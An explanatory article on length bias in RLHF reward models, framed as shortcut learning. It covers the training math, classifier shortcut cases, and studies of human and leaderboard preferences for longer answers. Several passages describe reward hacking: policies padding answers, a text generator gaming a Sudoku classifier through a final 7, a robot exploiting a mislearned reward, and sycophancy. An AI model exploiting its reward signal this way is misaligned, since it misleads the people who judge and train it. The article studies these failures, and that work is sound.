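# Shortcut learning as an explanation of length bias in reward models

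## What are shortcut learning and reward models?

Chatbot developers usually finish training a language model using human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they choose, and the language model, called the policy, learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Policies often write longer answers after RLHF than before. One suspected cause is length bias, a reward model's tendency to score an answer by its length beyond what the length contributes to quality. Shortcut learning, an idea from research on image classifiers, may explain this bias.

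*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows answers from a seven-billion-parameter model before and after such training. One question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before training, the model answered in 29 words that adults have developed the muscle memory to keep still and hold their posture while they sleep. After training, it used about 175 words. It still mentioned muscles, but said they help people "remain upright while sleeping". It also listed the discomfort of moving at night, the danger of falling, people choosing to lie still, and medical conditions and medications. It concluded that the reason is choice and comfort, which is hard to reconcile with its first sentence.

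Sometimes the longer answer is also better. When asked which mixture a strong magnet will separate, the same model picked paper cups and plastic cups before training. After training it correctly picked the iron and aluminium nails, and then discussed every wrong option. The average answer to the test questions from this dataset grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

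Training starts from a reference policy, a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers so that it can follow instructions. The developers then collect preference pairs, each made of two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the format with a question about who is president of South Africa. The losing answer is "Jacob Zuma", which is out of date. The winning answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The winning answer is correct, but it is also about thirty words longer, and the label does not show whether it was preferred for its correctness or its length.

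Not every label comes from a person comparing two answers. Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, only WebGPT has human judgements, with 19,600 comparisons of long answers to general questions. In the Stack Exchange data, the answer with more upvotes is treated as the better one. The pairs in the third dataset, RLCD, are made by prompting a model to write one good answer and one bad one.

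The reward model gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score, $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

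Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A pair of answers adds 0.69 to the loss if the model scores them equally, 0.05 if the preferred answer scores three points higher, and 3.05 if it scores three points lower. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change it.

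In practice, the reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. The earlier layers turn the prompt and answer into a list of features, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues point out that if the features stay fixed, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. So a reward model is a kind of classifier, and it can put weight on any feature that helps distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, because the loss doesn't account for why the feature helps.

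In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, a policy can drift a long way from sensible text in pursuit of an imperfect score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy. They measure the distance as KL divergence: the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of an answer, averaged over the answers that the new policy writes. The full objective is

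$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The optimal policy's probability for an answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Answers that the reference policy never produces stay at zero. Among the rest, small differences in score become large differences in frequency. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model gives the longer one 0.2 points more. At $\beta = 0.04$, the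 setting in the standard runs of Singhal and colleagues, the optimal policy produces the longer answer $e^5 \approx 148$ times as often. At 0.12, their setting for a heavier penalty, the factor is about 5.

A real training run only approximates this optimum. The formula reflects true quality only to the extent that the score tracks it. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score but leaves quality unchanged or lowers it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to PPO, solves the same formula for $r$ and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, so the reward model is implicit in the policy's probabilities.

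### Stars, moons and cows

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped a range of failures under one definition. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It does no better than guessing when position no longer predicts the answer, because it learned to use the position of the shapes instead of the shapes themselves.

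The paper sorts decision rules into four sets, each nested inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, useless ones included. "Call it a star if any pixel is white" gets nowhere, because both shapes contain white pixels.
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of them fit only those pictures and fail on fresh ones of the same kind, which is overfitting.
3. Rules that also work on fresh pictures from the same source. Stars and moons allow at least three of these: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller.
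4. The intended rule, here shape, which keeps working when position and size change.

A shortcut is a rule that correctly labels new pictures from the same source but isn't the intended rule. An ordinary held-out test cannot expose it here, because position predicts the label as well in the test pictures as it did in training. More data from the same source would not help either. Nothing in these pictures favours shape over position, so which one is learned depends on the network and how it learns. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in a picture.

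The best-known natural example of shortcut learning is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. Geirhos and colleagues took it from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but not "cow".

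Stronger evidence in the same paper comes from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, where each camera stays in one place and its background hardly changes. A classifier misidentified 19% of animal images from camera locations it had trained on and 41% of those from new locations, although the species were the same. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The background clearly contributed to the errors, but it cannot have been the only cause, because the error rate still more than doubled at new locations after cropping.

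### What corresponds to the grass

Each part of the cow example has a counterpart in preference training:

| Image classifier | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Photograph | Prompt and answer |
| Label "cow" | Label "preferred" |
| The animal itself | Quality of the answer |
| Grass | Length |
| Fresh photographs of cows on pastures | Held-out preference pairs |
| Cow on a beach | Good short answer next to a poor long one |

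Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) formally define shortcut learning for reward models in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. They divide the features a model extracts from an answer into those that carry the desired qualities and those that are spurious. A spurious feature correlates with quality in the data but adds nothing to quality when everything else is held fixed. The true reward depends only on the features that carry the desired qualities. A reward model has learned a shortcut if its accuracy falls steeply on pairs where the desired qualities are distributed as before but the spurious features no longer correlate with which answer is preferred.

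Length bias only partly resembles the case of an image classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows. Grass in the background has no bearing on whether an animal is a cow, but a second paragraph may contain the explanation the reader needed. It is therefore harder to separate desired features from spurious ones when the feature is length than when it is scenery.

The other difference makes shortcut learning a worse problem for reward models. An image classifier encounters cows on beaches only by chance, but a policy in training generates many answers and shifts towards those the reward model overrates, so even a rare error can come to dominate the policy's output. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting long answers still count as similar to the reward model's training data.

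### From annotation artifacts to reward models

The idea of shortcut learning came to reward models from work on text classifiers. In natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, a model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences to fit a given label. They often added a word like "not" or "nobody" to contradictions, and a purpose to sentences that were merely possible, such as selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that never saw the premise. It got 67% of the labels right on SNLI, a large dataset where always guessing the most common label gets 34%.

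Length was already one of the cues. Half of the second sentences with twelve or more tokens belonged to the "neither" class, and about half of those with five or fewer followed from the premise. Models that saw the premise also relied on the artifacts. The best of three such models scored 93% on the examples that the premise-blind classifier got right and 73% on the others. Since 73% is far above chance, that model had learned a good deal besides the artifacts.

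In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues listed annotation artifacts and word length among the shortcuts in language processing. They also counted reward hacking as shortcut learning, citing a Tetris program that paused the game forever to avoid losing. People had designed the reward in that example, but two papers from 2022 extended the problem to rewards that a model learns from data.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained simulated robots with the Bradley–Terry model. One robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward used the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. As a result, it rewarded moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The learned reward agreed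 with 97.6% of held-out preferences, but the robot that optimised it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The learned reward scored the first robot more than twice as high as the second.

The other experiment, in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022), used Sudoku grids written as text. A classifier learned to recognise valid grids from a million examples, including 500 invalid grids deliberately labelled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other example did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out data. When a generator was trained to maximise the classifier's score, about 85% of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, produced valid grids 75% of the time.

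This example shows the whole chain from cue to exploitation, with a reward that passed its held-out test. It is contrived, because a final 7 guaranteed a "valid" label, while longer responses in preference data are not always preferred. But Pang and colleagues list length among the cues that could arise naturally. They also treat such cues as a separate problem from outputs that the reward's training data didn't cover.

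In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied the word "shortcut" to length in a chatbot's reward model and borrowed their remedy from work on debiasing text classifiers. Singhal and colleagues (2023) cited the artifacts in language inference data as a precedent for their own findings. Deng and Yang (2024) coined the phrase "data-induced reward hacking" for shortcut learning in reward models in a blog post.

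More recent work starts from this link. Ye and colleagues treat reward hacking in general as shortcut learning, with verbosity, tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as instances. Their method, PRISM, penalises scores that correlate with such features. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) give less weight to training pairs whose ranking depends on surface cues. They add that a longer winning answer does no harm if the reward model would still rank it first with the surface differences neutralised.

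### The claim in three steps

A dataset can contain a cue that no model uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) introduces an automatic search for cues in text datasets and a test that edits a cue out of an example to see whether the model's prediction changes. In tests on two classifiers trained on the same language inference data, BERT relied on nine of ten candidate cues and RoBERTa on six. The cues for contradiction that affected BERT's predictions did not affect RoBERTa's. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on preference data for reward models and found interpretable cues, but they did not run the editing test on a reward model.

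Applied to length, the shortcut explanation therefore makes three separate claims, each open to its own test:

1. *The data contain the cue.* Longer answers win more often than the value of their extra length warrants. Researchers can check this on the preference pairs without training anything.
2. *The reward model over-relies on it.* If someone lengthens an answer without improving it, the score goes up anyway.
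3. *The policy exploits the reliance.* Training against the score makes answers longer, and training against a score without the reliance would lengthen them less.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published support for the whole sequence, from the surplus of long answers among preferred answers to a policy that greatly amplifies a slight skew. But the second step, in which the reward model learns to favor length, does not hold for every reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where short and wordy answers can be equally correct. An older model built on DeBERTa scored the wordy versions higher, while some state-of-the-art models overcorrected and scored them lower. If the third step is right, a policy trained against one of those newer models should write shorter answers.

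## Do people prefer longer answers, and is length a false sign of quality?

The shortcut explanation assumes that longer answers win comparisons more often than the benefit of their extra length justifies. Win rates are easy to count, but testing this assumption also requires measuring how much the extra length improves the answers, which is hard. If longer answers win because they are better, a reward model that favours them has learned something true about quality.

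### How often the longer answer wins

Singhal and colleagues tested the rule of always picking the longer answer. If length were unrelated to the labels, this rule would be right half the time.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Average answer | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | People comparing two answers | 19,600 | 169 tokens | 55.7% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | Number of upvotes | 100,000 | 236 tokens | 59.6% |
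| RLCD (conversations) | The prompt that produced each answer | 40,000 | 45 tokens | 63.1% |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The WebGPT raters compared two answers directly, while Stack Exchange readers vote on answers one at a time. RLCD uses no judge and labels the answer written under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" as worse, whatever it contains. The 63.1% therefore shows that the model tends to write less when told to be unhelpful, not that anyone prefers longer answers.

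The dataset with direct human comparisons has the smallest imbalance. People there preferred the longer answer only slightly more often, about 56% of the time. Yet after training on the same data, the average answer more than doubled in length.

### Three reasons to pick the longer answer

A rater may prefer a 200-word answer to an 80-word one because the extra words contain an explanation that the reader needed and that would not fit in 80 words. In that case the length was useful, and a reward model should reward it.

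Or perhaps the longer answer came from a more careful writer, who also checked the facts. The rater preferred it for that care, which the writer could have shown in fewer words. The label is right, but a reward model makes a mistake if it learns to reward the length instead of the care.

The rater may also have been in a hurry and assumed the longer answer was better. Length is spurious in this case too, but the mistake is in the label. A reward model that learns to favour length from such labels fits its training data accurately.

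Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate, because longer answers may be more informative. A chapter on style in a book about RLHF published by Manning goes further, arguing that people value style for its own sake, that style is bound up with information, and that a model provides value just by being more fun to talk to. On that view, an answer that people enjoy more is better, and there may be no error for the reward model to learn. This is more convincing for casual conversation than for tasks such as repairing a program, where the reader's enjoyment doesn't settle whether the answer was good.

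Useful length has no fixed price either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give an example in which the best degree of conciseness depends on the task. With $c$ for the conciseness of an answer and $\gamma_t$ for the ideal conciseness in task $t$, their example amounts to

$$R = -b_t\,(c-\gamma_t)^2, \qquad b_t > 0$$

Quality $R$ falls when an answer is too long or too short, and $\gamma_t$ is higher for a summary than for a story. A reward model that added the same bonus for every extra word would be wrong on many prompts, even if longer answers were better on average.

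### The formal test

*Reward Bias Substitution* makes the idea of a spurious feature precise. Write $R(x,y)$ for the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ for features of the answer such as length, politeness and confidence. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if learning its value does not change the quality you should expect, once you know the prompt and all the other features:

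$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\mid x,\,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\mid x,\,(\phi_j)_{j\neq i}\big]$$

By this standard, length is spurious if average quality is the same at every length among answers to one prompt that match on every other feature.

Whether length counts as spurious depends on which other features the answers are matched on. If these include the amount of relevant explanation, length may well come out spurious, because the matched answers then differ only in wordiness. Otherwise, length acts as a proxy for explanation and counts as relevant. The result also depends on which answers are averaged over, so length can be spurious in one dataset and relevant in another.

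The test requires answers that differ only in length, and these do not always exist. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the example of exclamation marks, because a very short answer can contain only a limited number of them. Length limits bullet points and headers in the same way.

*Reward Bias Substitution* treats length as the standard case of a partly informative feature. Longer answers can be more comprehensive, but length also correlates with hedging and flattery. A yes-or-no test generally classes such a feature as relevant, so length is usually not spurious under the strict definition. Length bias is still possible, because a reward model can reward a relevant feature too much.

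### Why preference data cannot settle the matter

Suppose every 50 extra words in a dataset's answers add exactly one useful fact. A reward model that gives a point per fact and one that gives a point per 50 words would assign the same score gap to every pair of answers, so they would fit the labels equally well. Even a million more pairs from the same source would not distinguish them. They would disagree only about answers the dataset doesn't contain, such as one with 50 extra words and no extra fact.

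Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the general problem in the language of medical trials, with the pair of answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. Researchers can learn the effect of a feature from these choices only if the data contain every combination of features and no hidden trait of the raters influences both the answers they see and the answers they like.

Preference datasets often contain strongly correlated features and reflect hidden traits of the people who provide the preferences. Separating the effects of two strongly correlated features takes a great deal of data, and it is impossible if they are perfectly correlated. Hidden traits matter when people write their own prompts, because the same trait can affect both what they ask and which answers they like. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive complex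 answers full of jargon, and like them because they are experts. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to favor such detail for everyone.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) also argue, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, that comparing naturally occurring answers cannot isolate length, because shortening an ordinary answer usually removes some content. They propose rewriting an answer at a different length while keeping its meaning. They sensibly accept a win for better content whatever the winner's length, but say that a win for a longer answer with equal or worse content suggests length bias.

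Even a perfect experiment of this kind on human raters would show only whether length changes their choices, not whether those choices are mistaken. To judge that, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the same raters, and experts may not provide one. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026) in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses using a shared rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interviews traced the disagreement to incompatible clinical frameworks.

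### Summaries of equal length

Some studies come closer to separating the explanations by adjusting for length. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. It learned to write longer summaries than the posts' own authors had written, and raters preferred them. To find out how much of this preference was due to length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the human choices, with a strength $a$ for each source of summaries and a coefficient $c$ for relative length:

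$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(a_A - a_B + c\,\log\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}\Big)$$

Setting the last term to zero gives the predicted preference at equal length. This adjustment lowered the preference for the model's summaries by about five percentage points, but raters would still choose them over the originals about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of the largest model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

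Length therefore does not explain most of the improvement. The regression cannot show whether the remaining third reflects rater error, because longer summaries also cover more of the post, and $c$ combines the value of that coverage with any such error. Stiennon and colleagues regard the trade-off between coverage and conciseness as a matter of choice.

The researchers did look for rater error in another part of the study, on news articles. Raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, and the reference summary only 5.54. The opening sentences were 50% longer than the reference summaries. Adjusting their score to the length of the reference summaries lowered it to 5.68, which removed most of the gap.

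That could look like a bias towards length, so the researchers examined 143 of the comparisons themselves. In 20 of them, the raters had favoured the opening sentences over the reference summary by three points or more. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point of the article, and ten included information that was not in it. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged reasonably. However, these raters were trained, were in regular contact with the research team and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, so hurried raters might do worse.

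The instructions given to raters also affect how much they prefer longer answers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), the researchers told raters to treat each summary's length as its budget, so a rater comparing summaries of 100 and 200 tokens had to decide which made better use of its length. Under this instruction, length had no significant effect on judged quality. The task was different from summarising Reddit posts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that some of the preference for length comes from asking raters which answer is better without telling them how to weigh length.

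### More words or more information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that longer answers win because they carry more information. They divided the quality that a judge sees in answer $z$ to instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x) \;\propto\; D(z\mid x) + H(z\mid x)$$

$D$, or desirability, covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. $H$, or information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it grows with length.

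The main judge was GPT-4, which compared different versions of its own answers with its ordinary ones. Answers made of three copies of the ordinary one added length but no information, and they won less than half the time. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the ordinary ones, so GPT-4 was evidently not rewarding length itself. The ordinary answers lost to answers from a prompt that asked for thorough coverage, but beat answers written to be concise.

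Human raters put the versions in the same order. They preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones 62% of the time, and the concise answers to the ordinary ones 11% of the time. Hu and colleagues then replaced the ordinary answers with others in the same length range as the version they were testing. The detailed answers now won 56% of the time and the concise ones 30%. Length, or something that comes with it, therefore accounted for a good part of the concise answers' low win rate. It may account for more, because each range was 200 words wide and a concise answer could still be compared with a much longer one.

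These results are evidence against the idea that judges reward length alone. They are weaker evidence that the extra length was useful, since any new text raises entropy, even if it is irrelevant. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a model was asked whether a tweet was offensive and wrote a very long discussion. GPT-4 preferred it to a much shorter answer, but the human raters disagreed. Labels from an AI judge may therefore favor length more than labels from people do.

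In the same study, all ten reward models tested scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest and its concise answers lowest, with averages of 4.09 for detailed, 3.23 for ordinary and 1.16 for concise. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but the human raters preferred the answers in the same order, so the order alone does not show that the reward models were wrong.

*One Bias After Another* draws on this work to argue that length bias is more than a simple spurious correlation. It proposes that length should not affect the score when answers are equally correct, so that wordiness never lifts a wrong answer above a right one, but it does not ask reward models to ignore length altogether. This standard is easy to check in school mathematics and much harder to check for requests for advice.

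### Votes on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between two models' answers, and it ranks models using the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added four features of style to the formula: length, and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. They measured the difference in length relative to the total:

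$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

Twenty extra tokens thus matter far more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. LMSYS normalised the features to make their coefficients comparable, and got 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS normalised by dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models.

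The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the operators added length to the regression, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with longer answers.

After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns against treating the new ranking as a measure of substance with style removed. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, but the regression attributes that improvement to length, so a model that explains its reasoning well can lose credit for it.

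In 2025 Arena, which now runs the leaderboard, added emoji and tone to the list. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though Arena again notes that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on human votes, which corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is not part of an answer's quality, but length may be, so correcting for length is a decision about what the ranking should measure, and we cannot tell from the votes whether it is right.

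Voters also differ between sites. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Findeis and colleagues (2025), who tested how well simple principles predict human choices. The principle of preferring neutrality to information matched 58% of the relevant labels in PRISM, another preference dataset, but only 41% of those from Chatbot Arena. How much extra length people will accept for more information probably also varies between sites.

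### When the labels are wrong

None of these results shows raters choosing an answer that is clearly worse. Wu and Aji come closer in *Style Over Substance* (2025), because they had a model write answers with known, deliberate flaws. Crowd workers, experts and language models compared the answers, and rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A very short answer can be nearly useless, so some of these ratings may be defensible. But the general pattern is hard to explain unless the judges missed factual errors or gave them too little weight.

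In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tried scoring several aspects of each answer separately, so that fluency could not make up for a mistake. They report that this significantly improved the judgements of language models, especially on factual accuracy, but not those of crowd workers, perhaps because the crowd workers had not noticed the errors. If so, a better questionnaire would not help, and they would need time and sources to check the facts.

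A held-out test cannot reveal such errors because the held-out pairs contain the same mistakes. Balancing the data by length would make length a weaker cue, but it would not separate mistaken votes from votes for useful detail.

Even a reward model that accurately learns a slight preference for longer answers can have a large effect on the policy. If a reward model turned WebGPT's 55.7% into a fixed bonus for the longer of two otherwise equal answers, the bonus would be 0.23 points. Under the standard KL penalty used by Singhal and colleagues, the optimal policy would then produce the longer answer about 300 times as often as a shorter one that was equally likely before training. This calculation assumes that the reward model adds no error of its own, and any reliance on length beyond what the labels support would increase the effect.

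## Why would a reward model rely on length more than its data justify?

Raters choose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the scores of many reward models rise steeply with length. Proxy use and simplicity bias could each cause this. In proxy use, the reward model measures quality so poorly that length is among the best evidence available, so relying on length improves its predictions. In simplicity bias, training makes a neural network depend more on easily learned features than good prediction requires.

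Padding an answer raises its score whether the reward model uses length as a proxy or relies on it because of simplicity bias. In the first case, the model would predict held-out choices less well without length. In the second, it could rely on length less and predict just as well, or better.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Suppose that quality $q$ has a variance of 1, and that length $\ell$, measured in standard deviations from its average, has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. The reward model measures length exactly. It also has a direct estimate of quality, $s = q + \varepsilon$, but the error $\varepsilon$ is random and has 16 times the variance of quality itself. The best linear prediction of quality is $a\ell + bs$, with weights that satisfy

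$$a + 0.3\,b = 0.3, \qquad 0.3\,a + 17\,b = 1$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.284$ and $b \approx 0.054$. The estimate $s$ varies much more than length does, so comparing the weights fairly requires multiplying $b$ by the standard deviation of $s$, $\sqrt{17}$. The standardised weights are then about 0.28 for length and 0.22 for the estimate of quality.

So length counts for more than the direct estimate, although it is only weakly related to quality. Padding an answer by one standard deviation of length, without improving it, raises its predicted quality by 0.28. At a fixed length, the answer's true quality would have to rise by more than five standard deviations to produce the same gain.

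Ignoring length would still make the predictions worse. Their correlation with true quality would fall from 0.37 to 0.24. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the share of pairs ranked correctly would fall from 62% to 58%.

The weights depend on how noisy the estimate of quality is:

| Variance of the error | Weight on length | Weight on quality estimate | Correlation of score with length | Pairs ranked correctly |
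|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 67% |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 62% |

The fourth column follows a simple rule. For the best linear predictor,

$$\text{corr}(\text{score},\text{length}) = \frac{\text{corr}(\text{quality},\text{length})}{\text{corr}(\text{quality},\text{score})}$$

A reward model that measures quality poorly therefore produces scores that closely track length, even when it uses its evidence as well as possible. In this example, the correlation of 0.80 between reward and length arises without any fault in training. It becomes a problem when a policy optimises the score, because the policy can add words without adding the quality that used to accompany them.

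A real reward model may not measure length exactly. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) considered it very challenging to recover an exact token count from a reward model's internal representation, so they used which of two answers was longer instead. But the example only needs length to be much easier to estimate than quality, which seems a safe assumption.

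*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) analyses the same problem in predictions about people. In its example, a school wants to predict a student's entrance score from their knowledge, but has only a noisy measure of that knowledge, such as an exam result, and perhaps the student's group membership. Knowledge alone determines the score. Yet even with infinite data, the least-squares predictor puts more weight on group membership as the measure gets noisier, so two students from different groups who know the same things get different predictions. If the groups later become alike, the predictor keeps treating them differently for some time.

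Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive a similar result for preference training itself. They study DPO with a fixed list of features, and assume that score gaps are small enough to approximate the loss with a simpler one. Write $\Delta\phi$ for the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. With unlimited data, training then changes the weights by

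$$\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

A spurious feature can gain weight either because preferred answers contain more of it on average or because it varies together with a feature that matters. Moya and colleagues prove that in either case its weight is "generically" not zero, and that the error this causes when conditions change does not shrink as the dataset grows.

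The word "generically" excludes the case in which the two contributions cancel. This happens in the top row of the table, where the model measures quality perfectly. Longer answers win about 60% of pairs there, but the model gives length no weight. A correlation between length and quality therefore produces length bias only if the model measures quality imperfectly or the raters themselves favour length.

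### Simplicity bias

Some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal, so Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, count only the excess as bias:

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

They distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). To vary these separately, they made artificial datasets with two features, an intended one and a shortcut. The intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time. The shortcut was usually less predictive and never more so, but they made it more available by amplifying it, in some tests to 64 times the scale of the intended feature.

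When the shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the better predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation produced it, and deeper networks were more biased. In another test, the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label. An image classifier relied too heavily on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable predictor.

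Length might be highly available to a language model for a similar reason, since every token adds to it, but this is a guess because these experiments did not involve text. A reward model's final layer is linear, so the linear result suggests that any simplicity bias would probably come from training the layers beneath it.

Simplicity bias can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to classify nearly every image, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But the networks trained on the combined images used only the digit, and randomly swapping the vehicles made no difference to their output.

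They then tested whether a network would still rely on the simple feature when it was less predictive than the complex ones. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. One feature needed a single piece and was 95% predictive, while the others needed six pieces each and were perfectly predictive. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, and dropped to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. Without the simple feature in the training data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%, so the simple feature had kept them from learning a better rule that they were able to learn.

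*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains how an easy feature can block the learning of others. Networks learn from their errors. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair's influence on the next update is proportional to

$$1 - \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the preferred answer is three points ahead. If the network quickly learns a feature that puts the preferred answer ahead, that pair then contributes little to learning other features. The paper defines starvation as the case where strengthening one feature in the data reduces the network's final response to another. In its simplest demonstration, the researchers shifted two crescent-shaped groups of points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. Before the shift, the network learned a curved boundary using both coordinates, but afterwards it used only one. Longer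 training, standard regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

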